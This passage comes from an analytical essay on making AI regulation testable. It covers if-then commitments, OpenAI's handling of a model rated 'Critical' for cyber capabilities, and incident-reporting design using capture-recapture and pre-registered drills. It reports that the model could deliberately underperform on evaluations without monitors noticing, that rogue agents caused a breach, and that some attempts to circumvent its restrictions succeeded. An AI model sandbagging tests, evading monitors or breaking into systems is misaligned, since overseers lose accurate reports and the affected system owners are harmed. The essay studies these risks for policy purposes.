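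Casper and colleagues direct much of their criticism at a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers. Bommasani's group wrote that the risks behind "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard". The group also set four milestones, including a taxonomy of risks and a blueprint that matches policies to conditions in society. Casper and colleagues call the milestones "unworkably vague" and fear that opponents of regulation could use such arguments to delay action. They also object that the article didn't disclose the industry ties of five of the 17 researchers.

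In July 2025 many of the same 17 people published a fuller programme, which leaves less room for disagreement. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also recommend defences that would be useful whatever AI does, such as more secure software. Nearly all of these proposals are compatible with the 15 goals, and some are identical to them.

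Bommasani's group and Casper's group still disagree about the size thresholds in laws such as SB 53 and about burdensome restrictions. Both consider training compute a poor measure of danger. Bommasani's group warns against relying on it entirely, while Casper's group defends it for process rules, since a developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold only has to do some paperwork. Before imposing burdensome restrictions, Bommasani's group would want good evidence of marginal risk, the danger AI adds to that of existing tools such as search engines. Arvind Narayanan, one of the 17, goes further in his work with Sayash Kapoor, where they argue that a state must justify restrictions to the people whose freedom it limits. Casper's group would sometimes restrict developers without evidence of marginal risk, but doesn't say when.

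A simple model shows why the standard of evidence should depend on the cost of the rule. Suppose a danger is real with probability *p* and would do damage *L*, and a rule that costs *C* would prevent a share *r* of that damage. The rule is worth adopting if

*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

Suppose the damage, *L*, would be $10 billion. A reporting duty that costs $1 million and prevents 1 per cent of the damage is worth adopting if the probability of the damage, *p*, is above 1 per cent. A licensing law that costs $1 billion and prevents half the damage is worth adopting only if *p* is above 20 per cent. Both groups can therefore consistently ask for more evidence before adopting a licensing law than before adopting a reporting duty.

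The model helps explain why Narayanan and Kapoor worry about estimates of extinction risk. If *L* is the end of humanity, almost any value of *p* justifies almost any cost, so the decision depends on a number that nobody can check. The dispute over evidence is mostly about *p*, but *r* matters just as much, and nobody has measured it for most AI rules.

### Do checkable rules neglect the worst risks?

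Legislators who favour rules they can check may get timely paperwork about small problems while leaving the largest dangers unaddressed. Casper and colleagues raise a similar concern about evidence in general, arguing that people neglect harms that are hard to measure.

A procedure can be easy to check even when the danger it addresses isn't. In November 2026 OpenAI published its safeguards for models in development. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), they include training without an internet connection and a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An inspector could test that mechanism with a stopwatch but couldn't safely stage the emergency it is for. Officials could even check compliance at large data centres with a complete halt to frontier development, about the most drastic rule anyone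 proposes, though they couldn't check the claim that a halt would prevent a catastrophe.

The objection is much stronger when the model can defeat the check. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, mainly by instructing it to, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing. In other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. But if a law required developers to test for dangerous abilities and file the results, a developer could comply fully and still file a wrong result because the model had deliberately done badly on the test. Legislators can still act on such a risk, as long as they don't take a filed result as proof that a model is safe.

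### If–then commitments

People who disagree about a danger can sometimes agree in advance on what to do if a particular sign of it appears. A trigger is an observation or estimate, fixed in advance, that obliges someone to take a stated action. The best-known kind in AI policy is the if–then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky helped to develop. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place.

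Transformer, a publication about AI policy, explains one of Karnofsky's examples, in which a model becomes able to replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. Once a model has this capability, its developer may release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer must also store the model securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights. Until a model has this capability, developers only have to write the plan and test regularly for the capability.

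Someone who expects this capability next year and someone who never expects it can support the same commitment to have safeguards in place if it appears, because the developer has to do little if it never does. To show that the developer broke the commitment, people only have to prove that the capability appeared and the safeguards weren't in place, whatever anyone had forecast.

The test is usually the weak part. Developers have to run it often enough to find a dangerous capability before somebody uses it, and in Karnofsky's example they also need to know how many failed attempts count as "reliably" failing. If nobody thought to test for a dangerous capability, it won't trigger any response.

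People also disagree about enforcement. Some want companies to make these commitments voluntarily, and others want the government to write them. A third option is a law that requires each company to write its own commitments and keep them, as SB 1047 would have done and SB 53 does. Transformer prefers this option because it expects companies under competitive pressure to ignore voluntary promises, but thinks too little is known about dangerous capabilities to put particular tests into law.

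### Fifty per cent of what?

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments that have planned for a slow arrival of artificial general intelligence should revise those plans if AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI has "substantially automated" more than 50 per cent of AI research. They would also have officials base security measures on evidence of what models can do, and aid for workers on evidence of what is happening to jobs, though officials would have to prepare that aid beforehand.

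But they caution against "trip wires" that automatically set off a strategic response. They write that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and that people dispute what a result means when it arrives. AI has also passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and none changed policy dramatically on its own. They therefore use the 50 per cent figure to require governments to think again, but they do not name an official who must do so or set a deadline.

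By October 2026 it was debatable whether AI research was 50 per cent automated. Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company was therefore above 50 per cent if "automated" means that AI wrote the code, but at about 12 per cent if it means that no human took part. Neither figure covers the rest of research, such as choosing a question or interpreting a result.

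The answer also depends on which tasks are counted. Suppose a team did 100 hours of work a week in 2024, and AI now does what used to take 60 of those hours. AI has automated 60 per cent of the 2024 work. But suppose the team now spends the 60 hours it saved on new tasks that AI can't do. If the new tasks count too, AI does 60 hours' worth of work out of 160, or 37.5 per cent. Two honest auditors could therefore disagree about whether the team had passed 50 per cent.

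### Forecasts as triggers

A capability test can't detect a danger until a model has the capability. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes acting earlier, on forecasts. The system would work like this:

1. A government agency or its contractor builds several forecasting programs from different AI models.
2. The programs get read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. They run in a secure system that releases only probabilities, plus sealed explanations for the regulator.
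3. Each program estimates the chance of specified disasters, for example over the next one, three, six and 12 months, if the developer carries on as planned.
4. If the estimate passes a threshold, the regulator steps in. The most natural step is to pause frontier development while people audit its safety.
5. Development resumes once the estimated risk of resuming has fallen for a fixed period.

Before any of this, the programs would have to perform well in tests against human forecasters. Catastrophes are too rare for such tests, so Abaluck would score the programs on more frequent events, such as model release dates, the test results of unreleased models and minor security incidents. In June Abaluck judged the best AI forecasters to be about as good as the median member of the public and worse than proven superforecasters. That judgment may already be out of date, given Alexander's later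 assessment.

Each forecast would need five parts, written as precisely as a contract on a prediction market.

| Part | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives the public general access to GPT-7 before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
| Outcome and severity | A biological incident in which AI assisted kills at least 1 million people |
| Time limit | By 1 June 2029 |
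| Place and population | Human deaths anywhere in the world |
| Causal role of the model | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially |

This is much better than most forecasts in AI policy, but it doesn't quite pass the clairvoyance test. Abaluck gives three examples of enhanced safeguards, and the clairvoyant would have to ask whether adopting one of them meets the condition. The last part is even harder to resolve, because whether a contribution is "substantial" is a matter of judgement even for someone who knows every fact. A named panel could settle both questions.

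A more serious problem is that a pause makes it impossible to score the forecast that triggered it, because each forecast assumes that the developer carries on as planned. If the threshold were 2 per cent, the regulator would build up a record of scored forecasts below 2 per cent but have almost none above it, where forecasts stop a company's work. Programs that raised too many alarms would therefore be hard to detect. Scores on the more frequent events would help only if skill at predicting them carries over to catastrophes, and the existential risk tournament gives little reason to assume that.

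Abaluck leaves the threshold for later analysis, except to say that a risk of extinction above 10 per cent within a year would require immediate action. He also acknowledges that a high conditional risk shows only that "some action is needed", not which action is right. For example, if terrorists who couldn't use GPT-7 would use a rival's model instead, blocking GPT-7's release would hardly lower the risk, while better screening by companies that sell genetic material might lower it a great deal.

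### What happened when a model reached "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a set of if–then commitments. Its highest level of danger is "Critical". A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks "of all severity levels", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would meet "a Critical standard".

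After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, safety experts told Fortune that the models responsible seemed to have reached this level. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…* (2026) also reports that Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project thought a plain reading supported the experts, but noted that "all severity levels" might require more serious flaws than the ones the agents used, in which case the models might not have reached it. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about the rating. In August it said it had assessed its earlier models as "High", one level lower.

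OpenAI made the Astra rating itself. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), after the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The table compares the framework with what the company says it did.

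| Under the 2025 framework | In August and September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security standards for a Critical model | OpenAI paused the Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements and continued the rest |
| During development, use safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | OpenAI isolated test environments, restricted network access and monitored Astra whenever it used tools |
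| Meet the same standard before release | OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient on 1 September and released Astra on 3 September, at first limiting advanced cybersecurity work to selected testers |
| Expect to update the framework before any model becomes Critical | On 18 August OpenAI was still planning the update |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described a slowdown "as required by the company's preparedness framework". The framework uses the word "halt", but OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 August that some training and evaluation was going ahead because it met the new requirements.

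It is still hard to show that OpenAI broke its commitment. The halt lasts only until the company has *specified* suitable safeguards, and it could say that it did so when it wrote the new requirements. It could also date the duty from 1 September, when it confirmed the rating and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same announcement, which would mean the required halt lasted no time. An outsider can't refute either defence, because the framework doesn't say what a Critical standard is. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written when the 2025 version was published, described the responses to Critical models as "not yet specified".

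The safeguards raise a similar difficulty, because the framework contains no pass mark and so no refusal rate would clearly have failed. AI Lab Watch had complained in the same critique that a framework with no stated level of assurance "isn't much of a commitment". In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one request in 12 still got past the model's own refusals. Other layers of protection may have caught some of those.

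OpenAI did accept delays and extra computing. It paused some training for two weeks, held back a large training run until 28 August, and estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the monitored work. It is unclear how much of this the framework caused, because the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face breach. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom offered another explanation, that more researchers would have left the company without a pause.

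### Commitments that companies can rewrite

Under OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, the company could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or below. In the 2025 version, OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels and replaced the limit on scores with its own judgement of whether the safeguards were sufficient. Nobody can tell whether Astra would have passed the 2023 rule, because OpenAI no longer publishes the score the rule used.

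The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, but OpenAI decides whether it has met those conditions. Fortune (2025) overstated the clause by reporting it as a willingness to release a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one.

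In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the document dated from 2023, and models were now approaching or reaching thresholds that its writers had only imagined. In May the company had published a separate document on its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond those duties. A watchdog that accuses the company of breaking a promise may therefore have to show first that the law enforces that promise.

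Anthropic had also once committed to pause training powerful models under certain conditions. In August it said no pause was necessary if it followed the safeguards in its new risk report. That may be correct, but METR's review of the report suggests outsiders can't yet confirm it.

A commitment that a company can rewrite at any time amounts to saying "if a model reaches X, we will do Y, unless we have changed the rule first." The company breaks this commitment only if a model reaches X while the rule is unchanged and the company then fails to do Y. A company that sees X coming can avoid breaking it by changing the rule first. But each version is a definite promise while it is in force, so outsiders can test a company's conduct against the version that applied at the time. They can also forecast the revisions, for example that a company will weaken a threshold within a year of one of its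 models first reaching it. Given how often Zhu found companies weakening their commitments, that forecast deserves a fairly high probability.

Companies have good reasons to revise rules they wrote before the dangers existed, so a revision isn't evidence of bad faith. Popper's view of rescued theories suggests judging a revision by whether it adds anything that could fail. Some of OpenAI's changes in August did. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An auditor with the company's logs could check within a day whether they had done so.

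A later proposal adds much less. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants rival developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. It has not specified the exact threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass. If the companies signed the agreement in that form, no outsider could show that one had broken it.

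## How to write a proposal that can be checked

Like OpenAI's proposal for shared limits, the sentence "mandatory incident reporting will make AI safer" is too vague to test. Most supporters of SB 53 would accept it, but it doesn't say who reports what, how soon, or what anyone would see if it were false. An author can repair a sentence like that in nine steps:

1. Split the proposal into its separate claims.
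2. Name the actor, the action, the deadline and the record that shows whether the actor met it.
3. Define each measure.
4. Choose a comparison.
5. Fix a pass mark and a result that would count as failure.
6. Name an independent checker with access to the records.
7. Pre-register the test, which means publishing the measure, the analysis and the pass mark before anyone sees the data.
8. State what changes if the proposal fails.
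9. List separately the forecasts on which the proposal depends.

These steps won't turn a bad idea into a good one. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang and colleagues compared research proposals written with and without a required falsifier. They concluded that the requirement made proposals easier to audit, but not better.

### Splitting the slogan

The slogan about reporting leaves out the steps by which reporting would reduce serious accidents. Developers must notice incidents and report them, officials must learn something from the reports and warn other developers, and those developers must fix the weakness sooner. Any of these steps can fail even if the others work. Arnold and Llerena worry about the middle steps. If reports go to a state agency with little authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets little benefit. Some state laws also restrict what the agency may share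 from companies' assessments of their internal use of AI.

The author has to decide which links to promise. The version below promises that developers will report and that warnings will lead to faster repairs. It doesn't promise fewer catastrophes, because nobody could test that soon enough to be useful. It separately states the value judgement that officials ought to hear of break-ins by AI agents even when nobody is hurt, so that readers don't mistake it for a finding.

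### Who reports what, and by when

Schwab and colleagues divide a reporting duty into four elements: who receives the report, what event triggers it, how much time is allowed and what the consequence is for not reporting. They mapped twenty jurisdictions and found only three provisions that state both a time limit and a consequence. The EU's duty on developers of the riskiest general-purpose models, for example, carries fines but requires a report "without undue delay" rather than within a set number of days. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) has a similar list that covers which events to report, what information to include, who reports and who receives the report. Neither list includes when the developer discovered the incident, and SB 53's report form also omits it.

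The trigger is the hardest part to word. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring reports of information that is unexpected, that indicates advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or that reveals a safety failure. The aim is sensible, but people would argue over "unexpected" much as they would over "materially increased catastrophic risk". A trigger closer to passing the clairvoyance test would be: "An AI agent run by the developer gets past a password or other access control on a computer whose owner has not agreed to this in writing." (Without the part about access controls, an agent that read a public web page might qualify.) The Hugging Face breach would meet this definition whether or not the agents deceived anyone. The definition misses other dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, so a real law would need several such triggers.

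Officials also need a rule for counting incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) asks when an incident begins and ends, and whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. About 1,200 agents communicated before the Hugging Face breach, so it could be counted as anything from one incident to several hundred. The specification could treat all break-ins to one owner's systems within seven days as a single incident. The seven-day limit is arbitrary, but setting one beforehand is better than arguing about the count afterwards.

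The deadline could be 72 hours after an employee, an outsider or an automated monitor first flags the incident, with a fuller report due after 30 days. Arnold and Llerena favour sending a short notice first, with details to follow, when fast reporting would interfere with containing the damage. The developer would keep a time-stamped record of all flags, including emails and complaints. A record of automated alarms alone would not be enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

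### How many incidents did nobody report?

The share of reports that arrive on time leaves out reports that never arrive, so an official measuring compliance also needs to estimate how many incidents went unreported. Biologists use a method called capture–recapture for a similar problem. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. If two-thirds of the second catch carry marks, the first catch was probably about two-thirds of the fish in the lake.

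Suppose developers report 20 incidents, an investigator working independently finds 15, and ten incidents appear on both lists. The estimated total is

*N* = (first list × second list) / overlap = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30,

so developers reported about 20 out of 30, or 67 per cent. The two lists together name 25 incidents, which leaves about five that neither list caught. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*, which compared official death records with church records, gives a direct formula for the missing cases: those only on the first list, times those only on the second, divided by those on both. Here that is 10 × 5 / 10 = 5.

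The estimate is rough because the counts are so small. A standard correction for small counts gives a total of 29.5 incidents with a standard error of 3.4, so the true total could plausibly be anywhere from the 25 known incidents to about 36. The reporting rate would then be between 56 and 80 per cent.

A larger error comes from publicity. The formula assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. But an incident in the news is likely to be on both, because the developer can hardly hide it and an investigator who reads the news will find it. This makes public databases a poor second list. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that they depend on media coverage, miss unreported incidents and over-represent large English-speaking companies, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns that its counts reflect who publishes.

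The table shows how badly this can mislead. It has the same totals of 20, 15 and 10, but there are really 70 incidents.

| | Actual incidents | Reported by developers | Found by investigator | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well publicised | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Obscure | 60 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| All | 70 | 20 | 15 | 10 |

Developers reported 29 per cent of these incidents, but the formula still gives 67 per cent. Nine of the ten matches are famous cases that both lists were almost certain to include, and the large overlap makes both lists look nearly complete. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of deaths at work in Norway, describes the same bias. When a case on one list is more likely to be on the other, the estimated total is too low.

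Swedish data on injuries at work suggest that less serious cases are more likely to go unreported. Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries*, compared 70,063 injuries in a national register with 44,075 reported to an insurer. The lists had 31,189 injuries in common, so the simple formula gives a total of about 99,000, of which both lists missed some 16,000. (The paper's text gives 13,522, but the percentages in its tables also imply about 16,000.) Kreshpaj and colleagues estimated that both lists missed 3.4 per cent of the injuries that put someone in hospital and 18.1 per cent of those for which the worker got no recorded hospital or specialist care. Near misses by AI agents injure nobody, so they are probably even easier to leave out.

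An analyst can apply the formula separately to famous and obscure incidents. In the table, this gives the correct totals of 10 and 60, but the estimate of 60 depends on a single match, and one more match would halve it. Researchers need a third list to test whether the first two depend on each other, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources. California has the beginnings of another list because its portal accepts incident reports from the public as well as from developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. But news coverage would also prompt many of those reports.

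The best remedy is to compile the second list from a random sample. If an inspector searches company logs from randomly chosen days, an obscure incident is as likely to turn up as a famous one. If the inspector found 15 of the 70 incidents this way, developers would have reported about four of those 15, and the estimated total would be close to 70.

That works only if the logs are complete, or at least lose records at random. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture–recapture to estimate how many AI agents' actions were missing from every log. In one simulation, logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state of the system. The method's 95 per cent intervals contained the true number only 19 per cent of the time and were barely wider than before. Nothing in the output showed that the estimate was wrong, so an inspector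 has to check how the company's logging works before trusting it.

Matching the lists can also introduce errors. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in a monitor run by the OECD. The two define an incident differently, and both sometimes combine several events into one entry. If a clerk missed two of the ten matches in the first example, the estimated total would rise from 30 to 37.5. Naming the affected system and the date in every report would prevent most such mistakes.

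### How much evidence a test needs

Suppose a state wants to know whether a new form raises the share of reports that arrive on time from 80 to 95 per cent. It could assign each report to the old form or the new one at random. The number of reports needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so a useless form would appear to make a difference in only one test in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, so the test would detect a real improvement of this size four times in five.

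| Change to detect | Calculation | Needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| On-time reports rise from 80% to 95% | 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.0475) / 0.15² | 73 reports |
| Yearly risk of catastrophe per company falls from 1% to 0.5% | 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0050) / 0.005² | About 4,700 company-years |

Twelve developers in two groups of six would take nearly 800 years to reach the second number. Halving the risk of catastrophe would be a much greater achievement than getting more reports in on time, but it would change the yearly rate by only half a percentage point, a thirtieth of the change in on-time reports. The formula divides by the square of the change, so a smaller change requires many more observations.

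Waiting for a catastrophe that doesn't come is just as slow. If the yearly risk per company is *p*, the chance of no catastrophe in *n* company-years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives the highest risk that a clean record leaves plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

Ten firms that each go three years without an incident provide 30 company-years of data, which rule out only risks above about 10 per cent a year. If each firm had a 5 per cent yearly risk, all ten would still get through three years without an incident about 21 per cent of the time. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes the same problem in a laboratory experiment. The experiment's three rarest conditions had too few trials for a tool failure to occur, and the absence of failures looked like the sharp change in behaviour that the hypothesis predicted.

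*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to safety tests. Ruling out a 1 per cent rate of harm takes 299 trials without harm, which a laboratory can run in an afternoon. Ruling out a 1 per cent yearly risk per company would take 299 company-years without harm, or about 30 years for ten companies. Three years without harm at all ten would provide some evidence. Someone who had thought yearly risks of 1 and 0.5 per cent equally likely should then give the lower figure a probability of 54 per cent.

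All these calculations assume that the observations are independent, which they rarely are. Reports from one company, for example, pass through the same legal department. If each company supplies *m* reports to a group and the correlation between them is *r*, the sample has to be 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times larger. With 12 reports per company and a correlation of 0.2, that is 3.2 times, or about 234 reports per group instead of 73. Having every company use both forms removes much of the problem. No similar remedy exists for catastrophes, because developers build similar models by similar methods and one flaw might affect them all. If the risk were entirely shared, three years without a catastrophe at ten firms would count as only three observations and would rule out only yearly risks above 63 per cent.

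### Drills, warnings and a pass mark

California is unlikely to receive even 146 reports in a year, but officials can create test cases by running unannounced drills. In each drill, the state would raise an invented alarm at a developer and record whether a notice arrived within 72 hours. Testing against a fixed pass mark also requires fewer cases than comparing two groups. For example, the state could hold 40 drills and pass the procedure if at least 34 produced a notice in time.

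| True share of notices on time | Chance that the procedure passes |
|---|---|
| 95% | 99.7% |
| 80% | 29% |
| 70% | 2% |

A legislator who would accept a procedure that is on time 80 per cent of the time should choose a lower pass mark. A legislator who wouldn't accept it may want more drills, because such a procedure still passes nearly three times in ten. An author who calculates these chances in advance has to say how much lateness is tolerable.

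A company that passes the drills can report incidents but might still not report an embarrassing one, so the specification also needs the inspector to check randomly drawn logs. It might require developers to have reported at least 12 of the first 15 real incidents that the inspector finds.

Testing the claim about faster repairs requires a comparison group. When a report reveals a minor weakness that other developers may share, officials could warn a randomly chosen half of them at once and the rest two weeks later, and measure how many in each half had fixed it by the end of the two weeks. Detecting a rise in the share fixed from 40 to 70 per cent takes about 40 cases per group, so seven warnings, each sent to a dozen developers, would be enough. Warnings about serious weaknesses would go to everyone immediately. Developers who got the early warning might tell the others, which would make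 the effect look smaller than it is.

### The checker and the registration

The state office that receives the reports shouldn't judge whether the reporting programme works. An outside body such as the state auditor could do so, with a legal right to read company logs and a budget that doesn't depend on the companies it inspects. Independent funding of this kind made auditors in Gujarat far more honest.

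The checker should publish the plan before the first drill. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls this practice, known as pre-registration, the most important protection against explaining results after the fact, and describes it as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue that AI policymakers should demand it, along with larger samples and the publication of negative results. They point to other fields that were slow to see the need for these practices. When researchers repeated 100 psychology studies, only 36 per cent gave a significant result in the original direction. In cancer biology, a project that set out to repeat 193 experiments repeated only 50, and the effects were on average 85 per cent smaller than in the original papers.

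Pre-registration doesn't prevent every failure. For example, it wouldn't have prevented the calculation mistakes that later researchers found in a 2010 economics paper on public debt, which governments had cited to support austerity. Publishing the data protects against such mistakes, so the checker should pre-register the check and publish the data.

A good registration specifies what the checker will report for each possible result. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), on experiments with AI models, tied every outcome to a claim written in advance and forbade lowering a threshold after seeing data. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) promised to report a null result as prominently as a positive one. For the drills, the registration might read: "If 33 or fewer of the 40 drills produce a notice within 72 hours, the auditor will report that the procedure failed."

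It also has to cover missing data. Theodoro pre-registered a test of capture–recapture on a working system, planned 300 runs for the main condition, and excluded 23 because of integrity problems. The method's interval contained the true count in 269 of the remaining 277 runs, or 97 per cent, against a threshold of 90 per cent. If the 23 excluded runs count as failures, the figure is 269 out of 300, just under the threshold, and the result changes to "not shown". Theodoro reported both figures, but a regulator and a company in a dispute would each quote the one that suited them. The registration for the drills should therefore specify that a developer who doesn't respond counts as late.

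### When companies work to the measure

Once a measure affects a company's reputation or its fines, staff have a reason to improve the number without improving the work. A developer could report only the incidents that are easy to write up. If 19 of its 20 reports arrive on time, it can advertise an on-time rate of 95 per cent, even if there were 30 incidents and it reported only 63 per cent of them on time. It could also split one incident into five prompt reports, discourage staff from flagging anything until the facts are clear, or stop looking for incidents. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a duty to report applies only to what a risk assessment finds, and nobody sets a minimum standard for the assessment, a company gains by assessing less.

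Random checks make this harder because the company doesn't know which days or which alarms the inspector will examine. How well they deter depends on the size of the fine as well as the odds of getting caught. If hiding an incident would save a company $5 million and the chance of getting caught is one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $50 million for hiding it to lose money on average. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. More inspections would raise the odds of getting caught, but with that maximum the company would still come out ahead even if it were certain to be caught.

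Using several measures helps if gaming one worsens the score on another. A developer that files only easy reports improves its punctuality but does badly when the inspector compares its reports with the logs. Counting break-ins by the seven-day rule removes the gain from splitting incidents. But with many measures, anyone can find a flattering one, so the registration should name the measure that decides the result.

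Inspectors also need to be rotated, because a company learns what a familiar inspector looks at, and the inspector may come to like the staff. Abaluck suggests something similar for forecasting programs inside AI companies. There would be several programs built on different models, developers would not know which ones were in use, and regular audits would check whether the programs had access to everything they should. A new inspector may need months to understand a developer's systems, but replacing half the team each year would keep some of that knowledge.

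Harsh penalties for the incident itself would make concealment more attractive. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites European aviation law, which combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, avoids punishing people who report, and removes identifying details. An AI law could follow that model by fining companies only for late, false or missing reports. This wouldn't excuse them from paying for any damage their agents did.

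### What happens if it fails

The response to a failure has to depend on which claim failed. If any failure led to repeal, a company that disliked the law could get rid of it by reporting late. Poor compliance should therefore lead to more inspections and higher fines. If reports arrive on time but officials can't use them, officials should revise the form. The case for repeal is strongest when developers comply and officials send their warnings, but the warned developers fix problems no sooner than developers who weren't warned.

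Repealing a law takes a majority, and legislators who voted for it are often reluctant to admit that it failed. An expiry clause ends the law on a stated date unless the legislature renews it, so supporters have to produce evidence. Campbell's experimental administrators similarly promised to switch policies after five years. Expiry suits expensive rules, such as licensing, whose benefits nobody has measured. It suits a cheap reporting duty less well, because the evidence would stop when the law expired, and a busy legislature might let a useful law lapse by accident. A fixed review date is enough for reporting, and expiry can be reserved for costly parts such as the warning programme.

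A law's expiry date has to leave enough time for the test. If the law expires after a year, when only two or three warnings have gone out, the test won't have produced a result. The law also needs a rule for inconclusive results, such as allowing one extension with twice as many cases. Otherwise, supporters could keep asking for more data indefinitely. Without a scheduled review, pressure to revise a law tends to come after something alarming, as it did after the Hugging Face breach.

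### The finished specification

The forecasts go on a separate list, each with a probability, a date and a note of what depends on it. If 2028 has fewer than the forecast minimum of 20 qualifying break-ins, the drills will still give a result, but the estimate of unreported incidents will be very rough. The list should also include the forecast that most such break-ins will happen at covered companies, since the computing threshold is based on it. An author who expects a catastrophe by 2035 can list that too, with a probability, but none of the tests depends on it.

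| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Value judgement | Officials ought to know when AI agents break into other people's systems, even if nobody is hurt |
| Actor | Every frontier developer covered by SB 53 |
| Trigger | The developer's agent gets past an access control on a computer whose owner has not agreed in writing |
| Action and deadline | Notice to Cal OES within 72 hours of the first flag; full report within 30 days |
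| Record | Time-stamped alarms, staff messages and outside complaints, kept for three years |
| Deciding measure | Notices on time in 40 unannounced drills during 2028 |
| Other measures | Share of incidents in randomly drawn logs that developers reported; share of weaknesses fixed within two weeks of a warning |
| Comparison | Developers warned at once and developers warned two weeks later, chosen by lot |
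| Pass marks | 34 of 40 drills; 12 of the first 15 incidents found in logs; more fixes in the group warned at once, significant at 5 per cent |
| Failure | 33 drills or fewer; 11 incidents or fewer; no significant difference after 40 cases per group |
| Checker | State auditor, with access to logs and half the inspectors replaced each year |
| Registration | Published by 1 October 2027; a developer who doesn't respond counts as late |
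| If it fails | Late or missing reports: more inspections and higher fines. No faster repairs: warnings end on 31 December 2029 unless the legislature renews them |
| Forecasts | At least 20 qualifying break-ins in 2028; most of them at covered developers |

With the revised proposal, supporters of the original slogan would know by early 2029 whether developers report break-ins, and soon afterwards whether anyone acts on the warnings. They may still be disappointed that it drops the word "safer".

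### The same method for audits

A typical call for third-party audits might read, "Frontier developers should undergo regular independent audits to ensure that they manage catastrophic risks responsibly." Almost any visit by a consultant would satisfy this proposal, and no finding would show that the audits had failed.

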